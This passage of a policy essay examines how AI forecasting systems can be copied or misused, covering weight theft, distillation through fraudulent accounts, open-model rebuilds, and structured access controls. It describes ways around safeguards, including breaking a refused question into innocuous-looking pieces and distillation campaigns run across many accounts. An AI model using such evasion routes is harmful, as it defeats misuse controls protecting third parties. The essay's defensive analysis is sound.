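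Weather forecasting is a reason to take the argument seriously. Forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they dominate, and more computing power hasn't removed that barrier. Daniel Reeves has also pointed to a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on sports results and box office revenue. If thousands of people betting money can barely improve on a simple model, there may be little accuracy left to gain.

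Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander's reply to Reeves, argues that the limit Reeves found can't apply to world events. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. In the sports data, using the markets instead of guessing 50 percent improved the Brier score by 0.04. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters improve on guessing by 0.13.

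Estimates of how far today's forecasters are from the real limit rest on rough analogies. Alexander uses a scale on which the average person scores about 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If the best AI eventually improves on people by as much as the markets improved on Reeves's simple models, it would reach about 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, an exceptionally strong team, claims to improve on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach about 65. He gives 70 to 30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best people. He more or less says that these are guesses built on other guesses, and he admits that he has found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor.

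Results since July fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is consistent with AI matching the professionals, who were still 0.26 points ahead in the summer. The bots gained almost 19 points on them between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but only one point in the following season. That could be the start of a plateau, or noise. Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

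The dispute is also partly about information. The irreducible term in the expected Brier score, $p(1-p)$, depends on what the forecaster could know. A strike may have a 50 percent chance to a newspaper reader, which makes the term 0.25, but for the union leader who decided last night to call it, the chance is close to 100 percent and the term is almost zero. A limit on predicting events from public sources therefore does not apply to someone who has read the union leader's email. So if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the biggest remaining advantage will come from private data, and protecting datasets will matter more than protecting forecasting systems.

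If Alexander is right, the systems themselves become much more dangerous to lose. Take a plan with five independent steps, each of which depends on a forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster who is equally sure about every question and has a Brier score of 0.097, about the level of today's best, is right 89 percent of the time. All five forecasts would be right in

$$0.89^5 \approx 56 \text{ percent}$$

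of cases. Cutting the Brier score to 0.05 would make each forecast right about 95 percent of the time and all five in about 76 percent of cases. The steps of a real plan would be harder to predict than the average ForecastBench question, and the people on the other side would try to upset them, so both figures are too high. But a government that could count on three plans in four working out, while its rivals could count on little more than half, might start some that it would otherwise have thought too risky.

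## How a forecasting system can be copied

Someone can copy a forecasting system by stealing its model's weights, training an imitation on its answers, or building a similar system from public models and data. Which route makes sense depends on where the system's skill is stored. Many forecasting start-ups run a scaffold around a language model that belongs to a much larger company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The larger company keeps the weights on its own computers, so the start-up can lose only its scaffold, its data and its records of customers' questions. Start-ups that train their own models also have weights to protect.

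### Stealing the weights

RAND (2024) chose to study model weights because they are the product of all a developer's spending on chips, data and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words and word fragments).

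RAND researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI laboratories. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from phishing to a military takeover, and estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed. According to RAND's press summary (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the strongest states might have more than an 80 percent chance.

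The five security levels describe the measures an owner would need against each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, encrypted weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
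| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, decoys, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during use, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

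The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed strongly about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

Nearly all the experts favoured confidential computing, which means running the model inside secure enclaves. They probably expected too much from confidential computing, since they gave their views a year before the TEE.fail attack. However, SL4 also calls for guards and a ban on devices near the machines, which would make such an attack much harder.

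RAND has since built on the framework by studying how the US government and AI developers could strengthen security across the industry, borrowing from the rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turned the framework's third level into 262 specific controls against 31 kinds of attack. A company could put these controls in place within six to 12 months.

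The leading laboratories seem to need that list. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

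The report is plausible because Anthropic made a similar admission in its August risk report. It said that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that, after the newspaper's story, Anthropic said countering such attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

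Most of the coverage concerned China, but a company "just below" SL3 may also be unable to stop one determined employee, because OC3 includes insiders. Going above SL3 would mean isolating systems from outside networks and giving fewer people access to the weights, which Rosen accepts could slow the companies down. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the laboratories to do "a lot more". Without such a rule, a company that tightens its security risks falling behind competitors that don't.

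### Small models and outbound limits

Under the outbound limit, stealing the transit agency's trip records would take 17 days, but stealing its 2-gigabyte model would take only 33 minutes, so the limit does very little to protect the model. Larger models take longer to steal. The table assumes two bytes per weight, except in the last row, which shows an invented model of the size RAND describes.

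| Model | Size | Time to leave at 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Transit model, 1 billion weights | 2 GB | 33 minutes |
| Small language model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 4.4 hours |
| Mid-sized language model, 106 billion weights | 212 GB | 2.5 days |
| Large frontier model | 2 TB | 23 days |

Developers often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and a thief who did the same could cut these times further.

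The agency can fix this fairly easily by keeping the model on a separate machine with a much lower limit on outgoing data. That machine only has to send out answers, such as a short list of stops that riders might use instead of a closed one. At 1,400 bytes a second, enough for a couple of hundred words, copying the model out would take about 17 days. The agency would need an exception for copying the model to a new machine, and that copy should require a second person's approval.

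The same approach is harder for a company with millions of customers. Suppose one copy of a 2-terabyte model, running on its own group of chips, writes 5,000 tokens a second across all its users. At four bytes a token, it needs to send out only 20 kilobytes a second, and a thief limited to that rate would need more than three years to copy the model. But a popular service runs many copies, and a thief who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different piece from each and have the whole model in a little over a day. The company can't lower the total rate, because it needs all of it to answer its customers.

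RAND's experts argued heatedly about this kind of limit. Some called it incredibly useful and said it would hardly affect normal work, while others thought it both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different companies. A forecasting start-up with a few hundred customers and its own model is much closer to the transit agency than to OpenAI.

Limits on outbound data can't protect a scaffold, because its program and instructions are too small. If they take up 500 kilobytes, they can be sent out in half a second, and an engineer could remember the main ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of know-how algorithmic insight. They have given it a separate set of five security levels and list 44 ways of attacking it. The people they consulted rated human threats, such as a careless conversation or a conference talk, as highly feasible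 for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole method. This is practical for a company with thousands of employees, but a start-up with ten can do little of it, and it is impossible for someone working alone, as Liang did on the winning Metaculus bot.

### Training an imitation on the answers

Distillation lets a developer copy a model's behaviour without a break-in. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and uses the answers to train a weaker model, the student, until it answers in much the same way. Each question needs to be asked only once, and the developer can reuse the answer indefinitely. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case from November 2024. Researchers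 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had them translated, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Forecasts are especially convenient for this. Suppose that 70 percent of a certain kind of pay dispute end in a strike. A developer who learns from real disputes sees only strikes and settlements, and to estimate the rate with a standard error of five percentage points would need

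$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} = 84$$

finished disputes. A developer who asks a good forecasting system gets an answer close to 70 percent after one question, and can ask about disputes that haven't ended yet. At $8 a forecast, the price Alexander paid FutureSearch, 5,000 forecasts with reasons would cost $40,000, which is within the budget of an OC3 attacker.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and it learns only what the teacher's answers contain. It would learn how the teacher weighs a strike vote against an improved pay offer, but it would not get the teacher's search tools or subscriptions, so it would still need a way to find out that a vote had taken place.

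Distillation became a political issue in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reported that DeepSeek had shown that fewer than a million samples from a stronger model could greatly improve a smaller one. Naveen Rao of Databricks compared distillation to carmakers buying and examining each other's engines. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Fortune (2026).

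A larger accusation followed in June, when Anthropic claimed that a campaign by Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic made the claim in a letter to two US senators and linked the accounts to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory.

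The totals are enormous, but the use of each account was modest. Over those 45 days, the average was

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{25{,}000 \times 45} \approx 26 \text{ exchanges a day,}$$

which a student or programmer could easily reach. Some accounts were probably much busier than others, and those would have been easier to notice. A daily limit on each account would only raise the cost. If Anthropic had allowed ten exchanges a day, the same campaign would have needed 64,000 accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) describes the interactions as innocuous and notes that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, which is why Anthropic asked the government for help.

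### The September advisory

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, sided with Anthropic and went further. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, and say the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept that distillation is generally a legitimate technique, but object to its use on restricted models, against the owners' terms and on an industrial scale.

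They recommend that American companies detect unusual prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses all of its allowance. When a company suspects distillation, they recommend that it subtly alter its answers so that the copier gains less from them. They also recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers share information, since each may see only a small part of a campaign. The Alibaba figures show why sharing matters, because 26 exchanges a day would not look suspicious until somebody connected the accounts.

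Altering the answers is a poor defence for a forecasting company, whose product is a number. If the true chance of a strike is 70 percent and the company reports 60 to a suspicious customer, the formula for the expected Brier score puts the penalty at

$$(0.6 - 0.7)^2 = 0.01.$$

Metaculus gained only slightly more than that, 0.016, by correcting its bots for their past errors. If the company shifts answers up or down at random, the errors largely cancel over thousands of training examples, so the copier loses little. But an honest customer whom the company suspects by mistake might ask a single question and bet money on the wrong number. Companies that sell essays or computer code can more easily change an answer without making it false. A forecaster would do better to shorten the explanation that comes with the number, since a student model would learn most from the reasons.

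### How much distillation explains

The agencies write that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. Their public evidence is mostly a list of which company copied which models, and parts of it conflict with the models' release dates. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but in that case the dates in the advisory are wrong.

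The volume of text also doesn't determine how much copied answers change a model, because developers use them late in training, when a small number of good examples can have a large effect. If the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, the campaign collected about 29 billion tokens. That would be about 1 percent of GPT-4's training data, which reportedly came to more than 10 terabytes, or roughly 2.5 trillion tokens.

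Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the ability of the company's Kimi K3 model came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China's real constraint was chips, and that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's to train a frontier model but could get 16,000. He was trying to raise money and has good reason to play down copying, but the shortage is real. The Reuters investigation also concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

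Distillation therefore looks like a good, inexpensive way to follow the leading system at some distance. That may be enough for a government that wants a forecasting system, since the best systems are only about as good as professional forecasters. The stronger reason not to worry about someone distilling a specialised forecaster is that they can now get a decent one without copying another system's answers.

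### Building one from public models and data

Chandak, Goel and colleagues published OpenForecaster, a forecasting model with 8 billion weights, along with its training data and code (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, December 2025). They started with Qwen3, a language model that anyone can download, and about 248,000 news articles. One language model wrote up to three forecasting questions from each article, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025, and another checked them. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 remained.

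Most of the effort went into keeping the answers out of the questions. More than 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer, and a model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting. A model trained on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied was better than one trained on 30,000 questions with only the leaked answers removed.

The training then rewarded the model for naming the right outcome and for giving it a suitable probability. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster got a better Brier score than GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many weights. OpenForecaster still trailed a few larger models on questions from Metaculus.

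*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this recipe using GLM-4.5-Air, a public Chinese model with 106 billion weights, and only 1,028 finished events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome, searching a news archive that contained nothing published after the forecast date. This produced 3,965 exercises. The team scored the model on 230 later events with a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so its scores are higher than those for yes-or-no questions.

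| System | Brier score (lower is better) | Most likely outcome correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained for forecasting | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| The same with OpenForecaster's training | 0.765 | 42.8% |
| The same with BLF, a published scaffold | 0.671 | 45.8% |
| The same with AlphaBet's training | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |

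OpenForecaster's training made the Brier score worse here, though it helped somewhat on a second set of questions. Ye and colleagues think the score got worse because the training teaches a model to judge articles that somebody else has collected. The trained model searched and read less than the untrained one, 8.3 times per forecast instead of 12.4.

The team gave the same articles to AlphaBet and the untrained model to see where AlphaBet's gains came from. AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better, so training had made it better at turning evidence into probabilities. Other models scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles AlphaBet had found than with the untrained model's articles. Most of the improvement was therefore in judgment, which is stored in the weights. Anyone with a public model and a thousand resolved questions can apparently now train that judgment.

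AlphaBet has not caught up with the best systems. Anthropic has released stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026. Polymarket's traders also forecast better than AlphaBet, which typically gave the true outcome about two thirds of the probability they did. Ye and colleagues didn't test the commercial forecasting systems, so the gap to those is unknown, but it is plainly much smaller than the gap between stealing a password and paying for a $100 million training run, and it can be closed legally.

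### How long a lead lasts

The table also gives a rough idea of how much a scaffold can add, which varies with the questions. BLF closed more than half of the gap between GLM-4.5-Air's score and AlphaBet's without changing any weights, but only about a quarter of it on the second set of questions.

In November 2026, Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. This is one well-informed person's estimate, and it will be easy to check. If he is right, a stolen scaffold would give a thief only about six months' advantage over anyone with an ordinary subscription to a general model.

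How long the start-ups keep their six-month lead depends on how much better forecasts can get. They can put each new general model inside their scaffold, so their forecasts improve whenever the laboratories' models do. If forecasting still has a lot of room for improvement, the lead could last for years. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the best forecasters are near the limit, the general models will catch up and the scaffold will be worth almost nothing. Either way, a laboratory targeted by state-grade attackers has much more to lose than a start-up, because its weights can do many things besides forecasting.

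### What a forecasting company still has to protect

Rivals can't rebuild licensed data for free. Chandak and colleagues had to leave out Reuters and the Associated Press, which no longer allow even Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, to collect their articles. A company that pays for such sources, as Mantic does for specialised data, can train and forecast with evidence that the public models lack. Stealing its archive would help a rival train a model, but the rival would still lack new articles, and it could hardly buy them openly while using a stolen archive.

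An archive of finished questions quickly loses value as newer models come out. Suppose a company has 50,000 questions about events that ended before 2026. These questions can teach forecasting only to a model whose training text stops before those events. A newer model may have learned the outcomes from its training text, and training it on these questions would reward it for remembering them. Chandak and colleagues point out that this happens to every fixed set of questions, and their method can produce a fresh set from recent news. A company should guard its latest questions, but it has little reason to spend much on protecting those from two years ago.

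Nobody can rebuild the customers' questions from public sources, and the questions stay sensitive for years. Like the search log of the CIA's analysts, they show what a government is considering. A million questions of one kilobyte each take up only a gigabyte, which a thief could copy in about 17 minutes at one megabyte a second.

Deleting the questions after a few weeks would limit the damage. But the agencies' advice on distillation depends on keeping records, because a company can't connect 25,000 accounts through logs it has deleted. The company could keep the number and times of each account's questions for a year and delete the text much sooner. Those records would be enough to catch a new account that uses its full allowance on the first day, but the company would have to look for suspicious wording before deleting the text.

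## Who should be allowed to use a forecasting system, and how access is controlled

A forecasting company can't stop other people from building similar systems, but it can decide who uses its own and on what terms. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the best-known way of doing this, which is to let people use an AI system under set conditions without handing over the system itself. Shevlane has since cofounded Mantic, a forecasting start-up that must itself decide whom to serve. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government, and some customers use its forecasts when they trade.

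Shevlane points out that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. A developer who releases the file loses control over how people use the tool. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Some users then couldn't use the chatbot, while others found substitute code online and could use it however they liked. A developer who keeps the file and lets people use the model over a network can set rules for each use, change them later and revoke access.

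Structured access needs two kinds of rules. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the system or building a copy. For example, if the transit agency let a contractor download its model, which is built to reject questions about individual cards, the contractor could retrain the model to answer them.

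### What each control stops

A forecasting company could combine eight controls, and each leaves a gap.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use only | Users who would strip out the rules, or keep the system after the company cuts them off | Answers already collected, and imitations trained on them |
| Identity checks | Anonymous users, banned users who come back, one person with hundreds of accounts | A borrowed login or a front company |
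| Tiers of user | Newcomers who want the most sensitive functions | A trusted customer who turns hostile |
| Stated purpose | Use far outside what the customer described | A plausible lie |
| Refusal of some questions | Openly harmful requests | The same request in harmless-looking pieces |
| Rate limits | Large-scale copying through one account | A few well-chosen questions |
| Logs | Nothing at the time, but they let the company trace misuse and close the account | Misuse that nobody looks for |
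| Delayed or coarse answers | Quick trades and close comparisons | Long-range planning |

Under its early rules for the GPT-3 language model, which Shevlane describes, OpenAI generally allowed harmless uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged case by case sensitive uses such as writing social media posts. A forecasting company could similarly allow questions about elections and interest rates, refuse questions about where a private person will be on a given day, and individually review customers who ask about troop movements.

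Rate limits are much better at stopping people from copying a forecasting system than at stopping them from using it to plan an attack. With a limit of 20 questions a day, one account would need 250 days to collect the 5,000 forecasts that might be enough to train an imitation. But a government asking about each of 52 possible weeks for seizing an island would finish on the third day.

Coarse answers remove less value than one might expect. Suppose that the company reports only the nearest ten percentage points. If the exact forecasts are spread evenly, the rounding adds on average

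$$\frac{0.1^2}{12} \approx 0.0008$$

to the Brier score, which almost nobody would notice. Even three equal bands, which we might call unlikely, possible and likely, would add only about 0.009 if customers took the middle of each band as the forecast. Three bands would still frustrate a trader, who needs to know whether a contract priced at 40 cents is really worth 55, because both figures fall in the middle band. They would also hide the difference between a week when allies are 45 percent likely to respond and one when they are 60 percent likely.

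A customer could recover some of the precision by asking a second, related question. Suppose the company forecasts that a strike is "possible", which means a chance between 33 and 67 percent. The customer then asks for the chance that the workers strike and a fair die also shows four or less, which is two thirds of the chance of a strike. If that answer is also "possible", the chance of a strike must be above 50 percent. The company could refuse questions like this, but customers could build them in many less obvious ways. Coarse answers also hurt the mayor as much as the speculator, so they make more sense for a free public service than for paying customers the company has checked.

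Delaying forecasts has a similar effect. A strike forecast that arrives a day late is of little use to a trader or a newspaper but just as useful to someone planning for next autumn.

### Graded access to hacking tools

AI companies have tried structured access most thoroughly with models that find and exploit flaws in software. These models raise the same difficulty as forecasting systems, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who plans to exploit them. OpenAI therefore began giving users more freedom in February after verifying their identity.

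In April, OpenAI planned to extend its programme for verified users to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic had just limited its strongest hacking model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI also chooses who gets access, and it was still deciding whether to offer its new model to US government agencies.

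Anthropic has since widened access somewhat. In October it merged its programmes into one with three tiers, and its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, investigating break-ins, confirming flaws | Also authorised test attacks and tools for them | Also authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
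| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must describe their security work and, for the upper tiers, attest that they run background checks and limit outbound network traffic. Every tier bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do, and it can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a breach of its policies.

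Anthropic also tested the access tiers on a benchmark of multistage attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). It gave the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten challenges five times each under the safeguards for each kind of user. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

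Four successes in 50 is a low rate, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an 8 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once

$$1 - 0.92^{10} \approx 57 \text{ percent}$$

of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because the successes may all have come from the easiest challenges. A member who hit nine blocks in a row should also attract attention, which is why the refusals need the logs behind them.

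The programmes have helped honest users. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some partners. These figures don't measure how many attackers the checks kept out or how many got in.

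The identity checks have become stricter over the year. OpenAI checks government ID and signals such as the health of the user's device, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the first of its hacking models to get its highest risk rating, to a small group of vetted customers. By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do (International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). A forecasting company could easily copy the network rule. The authorisation check would be much harder to copy, because a security tester can show a letter from the owner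 of a computer system, but a border dispute or a strike has no owner who could authorise someone to forecast it.

### Biology models and simulated people

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for checking customers in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that looks for dangerous designs will miss new ones. It proposes three tiers of customer checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A bank can't tell from a $5,000 transfer whether the money is dirty, but it can find out who the customer is and whether the payment fits the customer's business. Similarly, a forecasting company usually can't tell from a question about an ally's navy whether the customer means harm, but it can check who is asking and whether the question fits their work.

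*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools into four levels of risk and recommends making only those at the lowest level fully open. For the rest, users would have to show that they are legitimate, but the checks could be lighter if the developer hosts the tool and users only send it queries. Google DeepMind already works this way with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

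OpenAI sells a more capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to organisations that do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved staff. The programme began in the United States and opened worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who use its ordinary models. Its terms, in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, limit customers to the purposes in their approved application. Customers must name somebody responsible for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund.

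These rules are still rare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse dangerous biology questions, lists several unsolved problems with graded access, including shared logins and the fact that intent is much harder to verify than identity.

The most useful precedent for predicting individual people is a 2024 social science study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a standard social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85 percent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later.

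A bank of simulated participants could help a researcher predict how Americans would react to a new tax, but it could also help someone work out how to persuade one particular participant. Park and colleagues therefore planned two kinds of access. Researchers in general would get group answers to a fixed set of tasks, while those who wanted individual answers to their own questions would have to go through a review. The fixed tasks matter because a user who could choose the groups could single out one participant with a differencing attack, which compares the results for two groups that differ only by that person.

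The transit agency could follow the same division. Anyone could ask its model how many riders are likely to use a station next Friday, in a form the agency had fixed in advance. A planner could ask about groups of riders, and the model would answer a question about card 4417 only when the rider had agreed or a court had ordered it. A clerk can check consent forms and court orders, so the agency can usually establish whether a user has a right to a personal prediction. A company that forecasts wars can't establish this for its users.

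### What forecasting companies publish

Some companies that sell intelligence about risks publish rules for using their services. Recorded Future's *Acceptable Use Policy*, from a firm that sells information about security threats, bans targeted collection based on protected characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, and bans using the service to cause anyone physical or financial harm. The ban on financial harm is very broad, since a trader who profits from a forecast on a prediction market takes the money from somebody else. Noah Predict's *Acceptable Use Policy*, from a small service that predicts risks for insurers, shippers and governments, forbids customers to use the service to evade sanctions or build profiles of people.

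The new AI forecasting start-ups seem to be behind on access rules. Mantic and FutureSearch don't appear to have published rules on who may ask what, though their contracts may contain some. This matters less while a start-up has a few hundred customers and the founders know most of them. The operators of public tools that answer almost any question from anyone, like Metaculus's Autocast, don't know their users in this way.

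A simple written rule can be useful. Recorded Future's ban on ethnic targeting would plainly cover the proposed system to warn officials about travelling Uyghurs, even if the customer's government considered it legal, whereas a rule that banned only illegal use might not.

### Screening questions and screening accounts

Suppose that a forecasting service receives a million questions, ten of them from people who mean harm. It has an excellent filter that catches 90 percent of hostile questions and wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent ones. The filter produces

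$$0.9 \times 10 = 9 \text{ true alerts} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.01 \times 999{,}990 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

About one alert in 1,100 is real. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all will take about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year. For even half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 111,000.

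Now suppose that the company screens accounts instead. It has 20,000 accounts, of which 20 are hostile, and its check is exactly as accurate as before:

$$0.9 \times 20 = 18 \text{ true alerts} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.01 \times 19{,}980 \approx 200 \text{ false ones.}$$

One alert in 12 is now real, and a reviewer could spend two hours on each flagged account and finish in about 11 weeks. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that one in 1,000 accounts is hostile, compared with one in 100,000 questions. That assumption is reasonable because a hostile customer will also ask plenty of ordinary questions.

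The company still shouldn't close every flagged account, since that would drive away 200 honest customers to stop 18 hostile ones. A second check would help if it relied on different evidence. If the first check looked at patterns of use and the second at company registration and references, again with 90 percent detection and 1 percent false alarms, about 16 hostile accounts and two honest ones among the 218 flagged would also fail the second check. But one check or the other would miss four of the 20 hostile accounts, and a state that sets up a front company will give it good references.

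The 90 percent figure is also far too high for a filter that reads only the question. Suppose 100 people ask in which week of next year an island's allies are least likely to come to its defence. They include diplomats, journalists, students and officers from the island's own defence ministry, and one of them is planning an attack on the island. The filter must flag all 100 or none, because their questions are identical.

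If the company refused that question, the attacker could split it into smaller ones. When are the allied parliaments in recess? Which week has the worst weather in the strait? Will the ally's one aircraft carrier be under repair in August? None of these would look suspicious on its own. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in filters against hacking, which tend to judge each request separately even though the harm comes from a sequence of innocent-looking steps.

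An account's history is more informative than any single question. If a shipping insurer asked fifty-two versions of the island question in three days, then asked about one week in August every day, that would look odd. The same pattern would look normal coming from the island's allies, so the company has to know who the customer really is. Access control therefore depends mainly on identity checks and account records. Filters on individual questions are worth keeping mainly for requests about private individuals, where the wording does hint at the purpose.

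A determined user can also spread the questions across many accounts, so that each has almost no history. The identity check makes this harder, because every account needs a different real person or a convincing forged identity. The records that expose such patterns are also sensitive. Anthropic is preparing a partial solution for its business customers, which will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic's safeguards against misuse continue to run. A ministry might accept a similar arrangement with a forecasting company more readily than it would hand over a year of its questions.

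### The case for letting everyone in

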